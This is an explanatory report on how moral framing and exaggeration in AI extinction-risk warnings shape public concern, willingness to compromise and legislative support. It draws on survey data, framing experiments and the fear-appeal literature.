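# How moral framing and exaggeration affect public and legislative responses to AI risk

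## What counts as moral framing and what counts as exaggeration?

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm can describe the danger as a wrong that some people are doing to others, or as a practical problem with costs and possible fixes. They can also present disaster as one possibility or as close to certain. Researchers in psychology, communication and political science have long studied how such choices affect audiences, using messages about health, climate and the weather, but they have only recently tested messages about AI.

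The gravest AI warnings concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One of the best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, in which researchers and company heads called in 2023 for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date.

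### Moral and pragmatic frames

The comparison with nuclear war is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others. It emphasizes the scale of the danger and leaves out what AI is good for and who would be to blame. De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that scholars have never agreed on one definition. A common starting point is the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. He defines framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them prominent in a text. A communicator can do this to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment or recommend a remedy.

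A moral frame uses reasons based on right and wrong, such as harm, fairness or liberty. A pragmatic frame, which some researchers call nonmoral, uses reasons based on cost, feasibility or efficiency. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) used both kinds to try to turn American adults against new data technologies. In their first study, everyone began with the same neutral description of a crime-surveillance system. A week later, one group read about harm, misuse and damage, another about intrusion and lost freedom, and a third about the system being costly and unfeasible. A control group read only the neutral description again. All the persuasive messages opposed the technology, but they gave different kinds of reasons. People on either side of a dispute can use either kind of frame.

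It is hard to change only the wording of a message, and most such experiments also change the facts. The moral message described a harm and the pragmatic one described a cost, each with a factual example, so the two groups learned different facts.

Moral frames also differ in the values they appeal to. Huang, Yang and Chu (2022), in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, used moral foundations theory, according to which moral judgment rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to respond most to care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote separate climate messages about global inequality, national security and God's creation. Researchers use the term "moral reframing" for arguing for a position from values that its usual opponents hold.

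### One warning, rewritten

A plain warning with checkable facts gives a baseline for telling moral framing from exaggeration. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A plain warning based on this result might read: "About half of the AI researchers who answered a survey see at least a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something comparable. Governments should require outside safety tests before companies release stronger models."

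Here are four rewrites. Each of them would end with the same request for tests.

| | Keeps to the survey | Goes beyond the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Moral frame | "About half of the researchers who answered see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. Nobody has the right to impose that on people who never agreed to it." | "AI researchers agree that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Nobody has the right to do that to our children." |
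| Pragmatic frame | "About half of the researchers who answered see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. Faults are cheaper to fix before release than after it." | "AI researchers agree that AI will kill everyone within ten years. No investment pays off in a world without customers." |

Sentences in the same column share a factual claim but give different reasons for acting, while those in the same row share a reason but make different factual claims. The pragmatic sentence about customers is as exaggerated as any in the table, yet it contains no moral language. The sentence about consent gives a moral reason without overstating anything.

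Moral framing and exaggeration are harder to separate in live speech, because words of blame often also imply a probability. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* reported. One round in six chambers gives a chance of about 17%, close to the survey's mean answer of 18.3% and above its median of 10%. Few listeners will calculate this, and some may take the phrase to mean that death is much closer to certain.

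### Five ways to overstate a risk

In this report, a claim is an exaggeration if it overstates probability, severity, speed, certainty or expert agreement, judged by the evidence available when the speaker made it. The sentence "AI researchers agree that AI will kill everyone within ten years" overstates all five.

It overstates probability by turning a median of 10% into "will". A speaker can also overstate probability less obviously, by dropping a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Quoting the 70% without that condition attributes to Williams a forecast he did not make.

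The sentence also overstates severity, since the researchers' answers covered lasting disempowerment as well as death. The word "catastrophe" can mislead because it can refer to events far short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. Examples of such outcomes were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a lower death threshold. Its median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Citing that figure as if it were about extinction exaggerates the minimum death toll by a factor of about 160 million.

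"Within ten years" is also invented, because the general survey question had no deadline. Even accurately reported dates depend heavily on the question. Respondents to the same survey put the even-odds date at 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and at 2098 for the automation of every occupation. For the 2023 round, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a gap of more than 69 years between two similar wordings. A campaigner who quotes only the earlier date says nothing false, but the audience would probably want to know the later one too.

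A report can exaggerate how certain a risk estimate is without changing the estimate itself. AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Repeating the 10% without the second remark makes the estimate seem much more certain than Hinton did.

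Nearly half of the respondents gave less than 10%. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and the survey's organisers think people at the leading AI companies were under-represented.

A report can exaggerate a risk by leaving out facts, even if everything it states is true. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, describes a 1995 news story that 60 million Americans on a class of blood-pressure drugs might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The figure was correct, but the story left out that the danger fell mainly on patients with existing heart disease, and that the studies concerned short-acting versions of the drugs at unusually high doses. Some patients stopped taking their medicine after the story ran.

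### Why the outcome does not settle it

Detecting exaggeration requires a standard to compare the claim with. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) used the scientific paper behind each claim. It placed statements on a seven-point scale, from no statement through "linked to" and "might increase" to "increases", and counted a press release as exaggerated if it ranked higher than the paper. By this test, 33% of the main claims in university press releases about correlational studies overstated causation. A replication by Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) used the same standard, and neither team had to determine whether the claims themselves were true.

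The same holds for forecasts. Suppose one speaker puts the chance of a disaster at 20%, a rival puts it at 1%, and no disaster happens. The speaker gave that outcome an 80% chance and the rival gave it 99%, so it favours the rival by 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. This is very weak evidence, and it doesn't show that 20% was too high. If the speaker had said 95%, the ratio would be 0.99 to 0.05, or about 20 to 1, which would be strong evidence for the rival's forecast over the speaker's.

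A long record of predictions can show how well calibrated a speaker is, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches how often their claims prove true. If a well-calibrated speaker gives each of a hundred separate events a 20% chance, about twenty should happen. There can be no such record for extinction, so one can only score a speaker on smaller predictions about earlier events.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If *Challenger* had landed safely, the engineers' estimate would have been just as reasonable, since at that risk about 99 launches in 100 would avoid catastrophic failure.

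Price also argues from such cases that the worse the possible loss, the smaller the probability at which a warning makes sense. An unlikely danger can therefore deserve a strong warning, and calling for attention to it is not exaggeration. Someone may object that any absurd threat would then demand action if it were large enough. Price concedes that this objection has force in general, but replies that one has to rely on expertise, and that the probabilities researchers claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

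Intemann argues that whether a claim is exaggerated depends partly on values, because the amount of evidence it needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. She calls exaggeration hype when it is too hopeful and alarmism when it is too fearful. Her example is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who found in 1998 that a chemical in plastics damaged the eggs of mice. Hunt campaigned on the issue when there was little evidence about the chemical's effects on humans, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks they were wrong if one accepts that less evidence is needed when babies may be at risk.

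Whether to warn people on the basis of weak evidence depends on what is at stake, but it seems cleaner to judge whether the speaker described the evidence as weak regardless of the stakes. When the evidence is weak, "This may harm infants, so stop using it now" doesn't overstate it, but "this harms infants" would.

A charge of exaggeration depends on a baseline estimate of the risk, and that baseline can itself be disputed. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how an earlier AI Impacts survey framed its questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead answered that three different wordings had each produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. That is a fair reply to a complaint about wording, but it cannot show that the respondents know the answer.

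### What researchers measure

"Did the warning work?" can mean at least eight things:

- concern: how worried people are, or how likely they think the harm
- policy support: whether they favour a particular measure
- salience: how important they rate the issue compared with other issues
- willingness to act: whether they would sign, donate or write to a representative
- a legislator's attention: whether the office opens the message, replies or takes a meeting
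- a vote, by a citizen or a legislator
- trust in the speaker
- trust in the cause, including its other speakers

A message that makes people more worried about AI may not change which policies they support, how they vote or what legislators do. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A worried person may not know of any remedy, or may dislike the one proposed. Respondents can support a law in a survey without giving anything up, and may still rank AI below rents and hospitals at election time. A legislator can find a message interesting and still vote with the party.

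Even closely related answers can move by different amounts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book on AI extinction, where attendees filled in the same questionnaire before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the share who called the risk a global priority, which had little room to rise, went only from 93% to 96%.

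### What a study can show

The Harvard figures come from 89 people who chose to attend, and there was no comparison group. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers assign messages by chance, so if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the messages caused the difference. This is good evidence about cause, but usually only about what people say within minutes of reading. A field experiment also assigns messages by chance, but does so in ordinary life, for example in letters to legislators, and records what the recipients do. It tends to cover one setting and one kind of response. A historical case can cover years of politics and gradual changes in trust, but it can't show what would have happened without the warning.

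Experimenters often report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.2 is a shift of 0.3 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a random reader of the message would score higher than a random member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

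Small studies can easily miss effects of that size, so a null result from one does not show that there is no effect. Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 500 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.18.

Backlash occurs when a message moves its audience away from the position it was meant to promote, which is different from having no effect. If readers of a moral message end up less favourable than readers of a pragmatic one, either the moral message put people off or the pragmatic one persuaded more of them. Researchers need a control group that read neither message to tell which happened.

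The average change can also be near zero when people move in opposite directions. At Harvard, 60% of newcomers to the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments on moral appeals, likewise reports that the appeals backfired in some studies among audiences who knew little about the issue or opposed the message on ideological grounds.

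Credibility loss is a separate effect because it concerns the speaker or the cause, and it can happen even when the message succeeds. A listener may leave a speech more worried about AI and in favour of testing, but less inclined to believe the speaker next time. Intemann notes that trust can erode even when nobody believed the inflated claim. Researchers who ask only about concern and policy will miss this loss. They have to ask about trust directly or present a second warning. A second warning also lets them look for a false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to later warnings after earlier ones came to nothing.

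## Does moral language persuade, and does it make compromise harder?

Moral arguments change minds, but pragmatic arguments seem to change them about as much. The larger difference is that people who read a moral argument tend to see the issue more as a question of right and wrong, and may become slightly less willing to compromise. The best evidence comes from experiments on new data technologies by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, which measured persuasion, moral conviction and compromise.

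### Three experiments on surveillance and hiring

The researchers ran three experiments online. The first, with 2,151 participants, was the crime surveillance experiment. The second and third, with 1,590 and 1,015, were about algorithms that companies use in hiring, where the worry is that a private company will discriminate rather than that a government will invade people's privacy. One group read that the hiring algorithm was immoral, harmful and biased, while another read that it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description.

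Participants then rated their support for the technology from 1 to 7. They also answered two questions about moral conviction, the degree to which a person ties an attitude to fundamental right and wrong. One asked how much their position was "connected to your core moral beliefs and convictions". Psychologists call an increase in moral conviction "moralization".

The table gives the difference between each group and the control group, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

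| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1, surveillance | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1, surveillance | Pragmatic | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2, hiring | Moral | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2, hiring | Pragmatic | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3, hiring | Moral | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3, hiring | Pragmatic | −0.67 | −0.20 |

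Every message turned people against the technology, and within each experiment the moral and pragmatic versions worked about equally well. But moral conviction rose after the moral messages and fell after the pragmatic ones. The fall in the first experiment was small enough to be chance (p = .08), and that experiment's main analyses were exploratory. The researchers had registered their predictions for the other two experiments in advance.

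The third experiment produced the largest effects, possibly because its participants had not given their views beforehand. In the first two, participants gave their views a week before reading the messages, and they may have wanted to stay consistent with those answers.

Someone can become more opposed to a technology while becoming less morally invested in opposing it. For example, a manager who feels vaguely uneasy about hiring software might read that it costs more than it saves, which gives her a firm reason to reject it that has nothing to do with right and wrong. In the third experiment, readers of the pragmatic message became more certain of their position (d = 0.20) and more extreme in it (d = 0.44) even as their moral conviction fell, which suggests that moral conviction is more specific than a strong opinion.

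Kodapanakkal and colleagues also looked at which emotions might explain the change. Readers of the moral message reported more anger than the control group (d = 0.32 and 0.37 in the two hiring experiments) and more disgust (0.23 and 0.42). Readers of the pragmatic message didn't report more of either. People who felt more disgust tended to have stronger moral convictions in both experiments, but for anger this held in only one. People who thought more about the financial cost tended to have weaker convictions. These correlations are exploratory and can't show that disgust causes moralization. Fear had no association with moral conviction, so a message could frighten people about AI without making them more morally committed.

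### A bargaining game

Only the third experiment measured compromise. The most demanding of its three measures was a game for real money, adapted from Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020). The researchers told each participant that their partner held the opposite view of the hiring algorithm. Each player then chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to no use, and the pair reached a deal only if both chose the same one.

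The policy closest to a player's own view gave the partner none of the payoff, and each step towards the partner's view gave the partner another fifth, up to the whole payoff. The researchers measured compromise by the partner's share. For example, an opponent of the algorithm who chose the third policy from their own end was offering 40%. The first policy would have earned that player more if both players had chosen it, but a partner with the opposite view was unlikely to do so.

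Readers of the moral message offered their partners slightly less than the control group did (d = −0.16, p = .038). If offers are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the moral message would offer less than a randomly chosen member of the control group between 54% and 55% of the time.

In the game, people who had read a moral argument compromised less than the control group, who had read no argument. Readers of the pragmatic message offered about as much as the control group (d = −0.06, well within chance). However, the game doesn't establish that pragmatic messages leave more room for compromise than moral ones. The gap between the moral and pragmatic groups was only about 0.10, and with some 340 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

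For the other two measures, participants read about two hypothetical candidates for mayor who both agreed with them about the algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that fell short of the participant's position, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Readers of the moral message were more favourable towards the uncompromising candidate than the control group was (d = 0.22) and than readers of the pragmatic message were (d = 0.16). But they were no less favourable towards the candidate who made concessions.

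Participants also read about two managers who differed in the same way, one stubborn and one flexible. Readers of the moral message were more willing than the control group to work with the stubborn manager (0.15), but the difference between them and readers of the pragmatic message (0.14) narrowly missed statistical significance. The clearest result was that readers of the moral message were less willing than readers of the pragmatic message to work with the flexible manager (0.25).

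The researchers made ten comparisons on compromise. Five were significant at the usual threshold, three of them barely, and all five were in the predicted direction. These results make a small but real effect more likely than not. There is no known direct replication of the compromise results, and one would be valuable.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to AI campaigns. Participants read one message and answered within minutes, while a campaign repeats its messages for years. The researchers suggest that repetition might enlarge the effects. They also note that people may think about data technologies less often than about abortion or immigration, so results could differ on an issue with established political camps. AI seems closer to data technologies in this respect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy,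 start from the observation that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue.

### What conviction does in politics

The compromise results fit wider research on moral conviction, much of it by the psychologist Linda Skitka. As *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises it, people experience some attitudes as matters of objective right and wrong that apply to everyone. People with such attitudes tend to be less tolerant of opposing views and harder for a majority to sway. Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, and Delton and colleagues found that these people are also less willing to make political deals. Kodapanakkal and colleagues liken asking someone with a truly strong moral conviction to give ground to asking for a compromise "on the answer to 2 + 2".

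Much of this research compares people who already differ in conviction and may differ in other ways too. Someone who sees immigration as a moral issue may also follow politics more closely or belong to a more combative party. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. An earlier experiment by Marietta (2008) found that moral rhetoric led people to reason in more absolute terms than pragmatic rhetoric did. But the study was too small, and without a control group it could not show which kind of rhetoric had made the difference.

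Moral language can also affect how people see the speaker. Van Zant and Moore found that people support a policy more when leaders give moral reasons for it (*Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, 2015). This seems to conflict with the finding that moral and pragmatic messages persuade equally well. Perhaps the results differ because an audience may take a leader's moral reasons as a sign of good character, and the messages about surveillance and hiring did not come from a leader. Van Zant and Moore found no moralization, but Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that Van Zant and Moore's messages were very brief.

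*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) found that audiences judged leaders who abandoned a moral position to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than leaders who abandoned a pragmatic one. Even people who agreed with the new position judged them more hypocritical. A moral argument may therefore win a leader more support at first but make a later compromise more damaging to their reputation.

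There is also a good case for moralization. People with moral convictions are more active in politics and civic life, and more likely to join collective action. One study that Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite found that people joined Italy's water movement partly because they felt someone had violated their rights. If only a small part of the public cares about AI policy, a campaign may gain more from a thousand people who will write letters than from ten thousand who mildly agree with it.

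Refusing to compromise can also be the right response if the proposed deal would leave the main danger in place. Kodapanakkal and colleagues similarly concede that entrenching people in a new attitude is a reasonable goal for someone who thinks the attitude is morally correct. Entrenchment becomes a problem when the aim is to bridge a divide or pass a bill in a divided legislature. It is also a problem if the warning turns out to be wrong, because people who treat it as a moral truth may be slower to drop it.

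The evidence that moral language makes compromise harder is stronger than the evidence that it increases participation. The experiments on surveillance and hiring measured the loss of compromise directly but didn't measure participation. The link between conviction and participation comes mostly from comparing people who already differed in conviction. Nobody seems to have shown that a single moral message about a new technology gets people to attend a meeting.

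### Arguing from the other side's values

Another possible reason moral messages often fail to persuade opponents is that people usually argue from their own values. In moral reframing, which is meant to fix this, people argue from their opponents' values instead.

To reframe an argument, a speaker keeps the policy fixed, identifies who opposes it, and finds a value those opponents hold that really connects to the policy. The argument then rests on that value instead of the one the speaker would naturally have used.

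*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Völkel and Feinberg, 2016) describes two examples from Feinberg and Willer (2015). Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans, but not after reading that they deserve equal treatment. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty, but not after reading that they make the United States the greatest nation in the world. In a 2013 experiment, Feinberg and Willer made conservatives more favourable to environmental protection by writing about purity instead of harm.

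Völkel and Feinberg extended the idea to candidates. In August 2016 they showed 397 Americans one of two messages against Donald Trump. One said that he had been disloyal to his country and had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War. The other said that he discriminated against Muslims and treated people unfairly. Conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for him about 19 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read the fairness message (95% confidence interval about 6 to 32 points). Moderates and liberals showed no clear difference. In a second study, liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after reading a fairness message against her than after reading a loyalty message.

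Neither comparison included people who had read no message, so the fairness message may have raised conservatives' support for Trump by annoying them. The two messages also made different accusations, and a conservative might care more about draft-dodging than about discrimination however they were framed.

### When reframing fails

Reframing also worked in a larger test. In two experiments with 4,138 Americans in total, a presidential candidate with a progressive economic programme won more support by arguing from patriotism, family and tradition than by arguing from equality and social justice. In the experiment with a nationally representative sample, support was four points higher on a 100-point scale across all participants and ten points higher among conservatives. Support among liberals did not change significantly.

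Other tests have been less encouraging. Day, Fiske and colleagues (2014) found that moral frames entrenched people's existing views in both of their studies but converted opponents in only one. Participants read morally framed positions on subjects such as immigration and the environment and wrote arguments in support of them. In the first study, which used conservative positions, conservatives became more conservative when the frames appealed to their values, but liberals did not move to the right. In the second, which used liberal positions, liberals became more liberal, and conservatives moved somewhat to the left when the frames appealed to conservative values.

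Entrenchment may suit a campaign that wants its own supporters to hold firm. But if the campaign tells funders or legislators that a new frame persuades opponents, it should check that the frame has changed opponents' views and not just supporters'.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues had designed their first experiment to test reframing too. They expected people whose attitudes rested on harm to respond best to the harm message, and people whose attitudes rested on liberty to respond best to the liberty message. Instead, every message worked on everyone. In *Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered experiment on climate messages with 715 American adults, matching the frame to people's values did not increase policy support or make the message seem more effective, but a mismatch made it seem less effective. Both studies suggest less benefit from matching than the early ones did. A speaker may gain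 little by matching a message to an audience's values, but may lose something by choosing a message that clashes with them. Reframing may not shift some positions at all. American conservatives remained opposed to a universal basic income even when a survey experiment stressed the parts that fit their ideology.

Reframing a message for opponents can also reduce support among people who already agree with it. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes experiments in which liberals were much more willing to back a message against separating migrant families when it appealed to care and fairness than when it used conservative moral language. The choice of moral language made little difference to conservatives who read about border control. If a liberal group rewrites its AI warnings for conservatives, its own members may therefore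 be reluctant to share them.

### Reframing and moral objections to AI

The closest thing to a test of moral reframing on AI comes from medicine. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) found that more conservative Americans trusted AI somewhat less with serious tasks such as driving and diagnosis. To try to reduce this distrust, they gave 400 people one of two arguments for AI in healthcare. One was that AI would make good care available more fairly. The other, reframed to appeal to conservatives through purity, was that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. Conservatives responded about equally to both, but liberals were less supportive after the purity argument (an average of 7.07, against 7.90 after the fairness argument).

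Castelo and Ward then recruited 200 conservatives and added patriotism and tradition to the purity argument. After they excluded people who had rushed through the survey, average support was nearly the same with the conservative argument (6.23) as with the liberal one (6.26). With fewer than 100 people per group, the study could easily have missed an effect of d = 0.2, and its results only make effects larger than about 0.3 unlikely.

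These arguments also asked people to accept AI, whereas a campaign for regulation asks them to support limits on it, and conservatives who already distrust AI may need less persuading to do that. No published experiment appears to have tested moral reframing of AI regulation. The closest result for conservatives comes from Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), in which they grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about present problems and future risks, but the study did not test one moral frame against another.

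No known study has tested a religious appeal for AI regulation either. *God or the Machine* (2026), which includes a sample of 411 religious Americans, links stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI. Its possible explanations include the belief that God created people in his image and a dislike of playing God. This suggests that religious people might be receptive to appeals to human dignity or the limits of human power. But someone can dislike AI for religious reasons and also dislike government regulation, so we can't predict their response to a bill from their attitude towards AI alone.

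Some people already object to AI on moral grounds. The preprint *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies of these objections. The first found that news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 contained about as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food. Later studies asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright, and most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction. They said that greater benefits would not change their view, that a little of the use was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the preprint found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and AI in legal work disregarded the risks and benefits.

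People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to others, which may reflect a single moral sentiment behind all the answers. Either 75 or 573 days later, the researchers gave some of the participants a task in which using AI would have helped them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, so the survey answers did track behavior. This doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the difference, since some people may dislike AI for other reasons and moralize the dislike.

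People who moralized AI usually justified their opposition in practical terms, so a speaker's language is a poor guide to whether their objection is moral. A voter who complains that AI wastes electricity, for example, may still object after data centres become more efficient. Likewise, the audience for a pragmatic message may include people who oppose AI on moral grounds.

*Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) stresses in its introduction that these opponents are a minority. The wider public seems to distinguish more between uses. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each person rated how acceptable 12 of them were and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability. Together, these five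 qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the public found the different uses.

That figure describes the average answer for each use, not individual answers, which varied a good deal. Even so, it seems to conflict with the idea that attitudes to AI are one general moral feeling, because if benefits and risks help predict what the public accepts, then consequences seem to matter. Both findings can be true if most people weigh consequences while a minority of opponents say they would not. Some of those opponents may also overstate how fixed their views are, since it is easy to tell a survey that no benefit would change one's mind.

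The distinction between principle and consequence is especially important for AI warnings. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons separately from objections based on how many civilians the weapons would kill or whether they would start wars. The statements it used to measure principled opposition included that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. Most extinction warnings object to AI because of what might happen, so if a reliable test showed that a model was safe, the objection to that model would largely disappear. The test would not sway someone who thinks AI art is wrong in itself, and that person might be an unreliable ally for a campaign that wants AI companies to keep operating under supervision.

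### A testing bill, argued both ways

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill requiring an outside laboratory to test every powerful new AI model for 90 days before release. One group of voters hears that companies have no right to expose people to a danger they never accepted. Another hears that finding a fault in the laboratory costs less than repairing the damage later. Based on the evidence from surveillance and hiring, the two arguments should persuade about the same number of people.

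The bill's opponents then offer amendments. No experiment has tested these, but the reasons each group has heard suggest how it might respond.

| Amendment | After the moral argument | After the pragmatic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cut testing to 45 days | Acceptable if the tests still find the dangers | Acceptable if the savings outweigh the faults missed |
| Exempt small companies | Hard to accept, since a small company's model can also hurt people | Acceptable if tests cost small companies more than they prevent |
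| Let insured companies skip the test | Unacceptable, since paying for harm is different from having permission | Acceptable if the insurance covers the likely losses |

The pragmatic group has more room to bargain, but it can also lose the bill by conceding too much. Suppose supporters say that testing a model costs $10 million and prevents $30 million in expected losses. If a new study cuts the second figure to $5 million, the cost argument favours the opponents. Voters who heard the moral argument have less reason to care about the study, which could help a lot when a bill faces years of lobbying.

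The two groups would overlap heavily. Suppose there were six versions of the bill, from the full text to nothing, with the same payoffs as in the bargaining game. If offers had a standard deviation of 0.25, an effect of d = 0.16 would lower the average offer by 0.04, or one-fifth of the gap between adjacent versions. The average would fall by the same amount if one voter in five held out for the next stronger version and the other four didn't change their choice. That might matter in a close vote, but it's a much smaller effect than a general refusal to compromise.

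A third group might hear a conservative version of the argument, that American families should not be test subjects for companies that answer to nobody. If it persuades them, they will bring their own conditions, which might include stricter tests for foreign models and an exemption for the armed forces. The first group could find these conditions outrageous, and the campaign's supporters would then argue over amendments even though they agreed on the bill.

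The bill's sponsor also risks the charge of hypocrisy that Kreps and colleagues studied if she calls untested release a wrong and then votes for the insurance amendment. A sponsor who argued from cost can defend the same vote by saying that the figures changed. She might protect herself by treating only the independent test as a matter of principle and saying from the start that the number of days is negotiable. She would still have to reject the insurance amendment, but she could accept 45 days.

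## Do frightening messages about health and climate work or backfire?

Frightening messages about health usually work a little, and they work better when they also tell people how to avoid the danger. Those about climate have more mixed results, depending on the audience and what the speaker wants people to do. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. They have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, and this research is much older and larger than the research on messages about AI.

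### Acting on the danger or on the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals fail. She applied it to public risks such as nuclear power in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

According to Witte, a listener first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small or remote, the listener does nothing. If it seems serious, the listener then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

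In Witte's example, a woman who often goes to the beach learns that she is at risk of skin cancer. If she thinks sunscreen will protect her and that she can use it properly, she plans to wear it next time. Witte calls this danger control. If she thinks it is already too late to reduce the danger, she tries to reduce her fear instead. She might decide not to think about skin cancer, tell herself the risk is exaggerated, or resent the speaker for trying to manipulate her. Witte calls this fear control, and people who respond this way are less likely to take the precaution.

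The threat determines how strongly the woman reacts, while efficacy determines whether she tries to control the danger or her fear. She switches from controlling the danger to controlling her fear at what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat starts to seem greater than her ability to deal with it. Suppose, for illustration, that her confidence in sunscreen is 6 on a ten-point scale. Warnings that raise her sense of threat from 2 to 5 make her more determined to use it, but a warning that raises it to 8 makes her give up. If her confidence were close to 0, almost any warning would make her give up, and if it were 10, none would. Threat and efficacy are both judged subjectively, so a campaigner would have to measure both perceptions to know which side of the critical point an audience is on.

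A warning can also fail because it frightens too few people. In 1988, American officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public hardly responded because most people thought the danger was slight.

Reassurance can also fail if it doesn't tell people how they can be protected. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities told the public that reactors in their own countries were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity.

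### What the average fear appeal does

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest test of these ideas in its time. This meta-analysis pooled the results of experiments from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening message, a neutral one or none at all.

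On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). They raised fear itself much more, by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it. A campaign that clearly frightens its audience will therefore probably have a much smaller effect on what people think or do.

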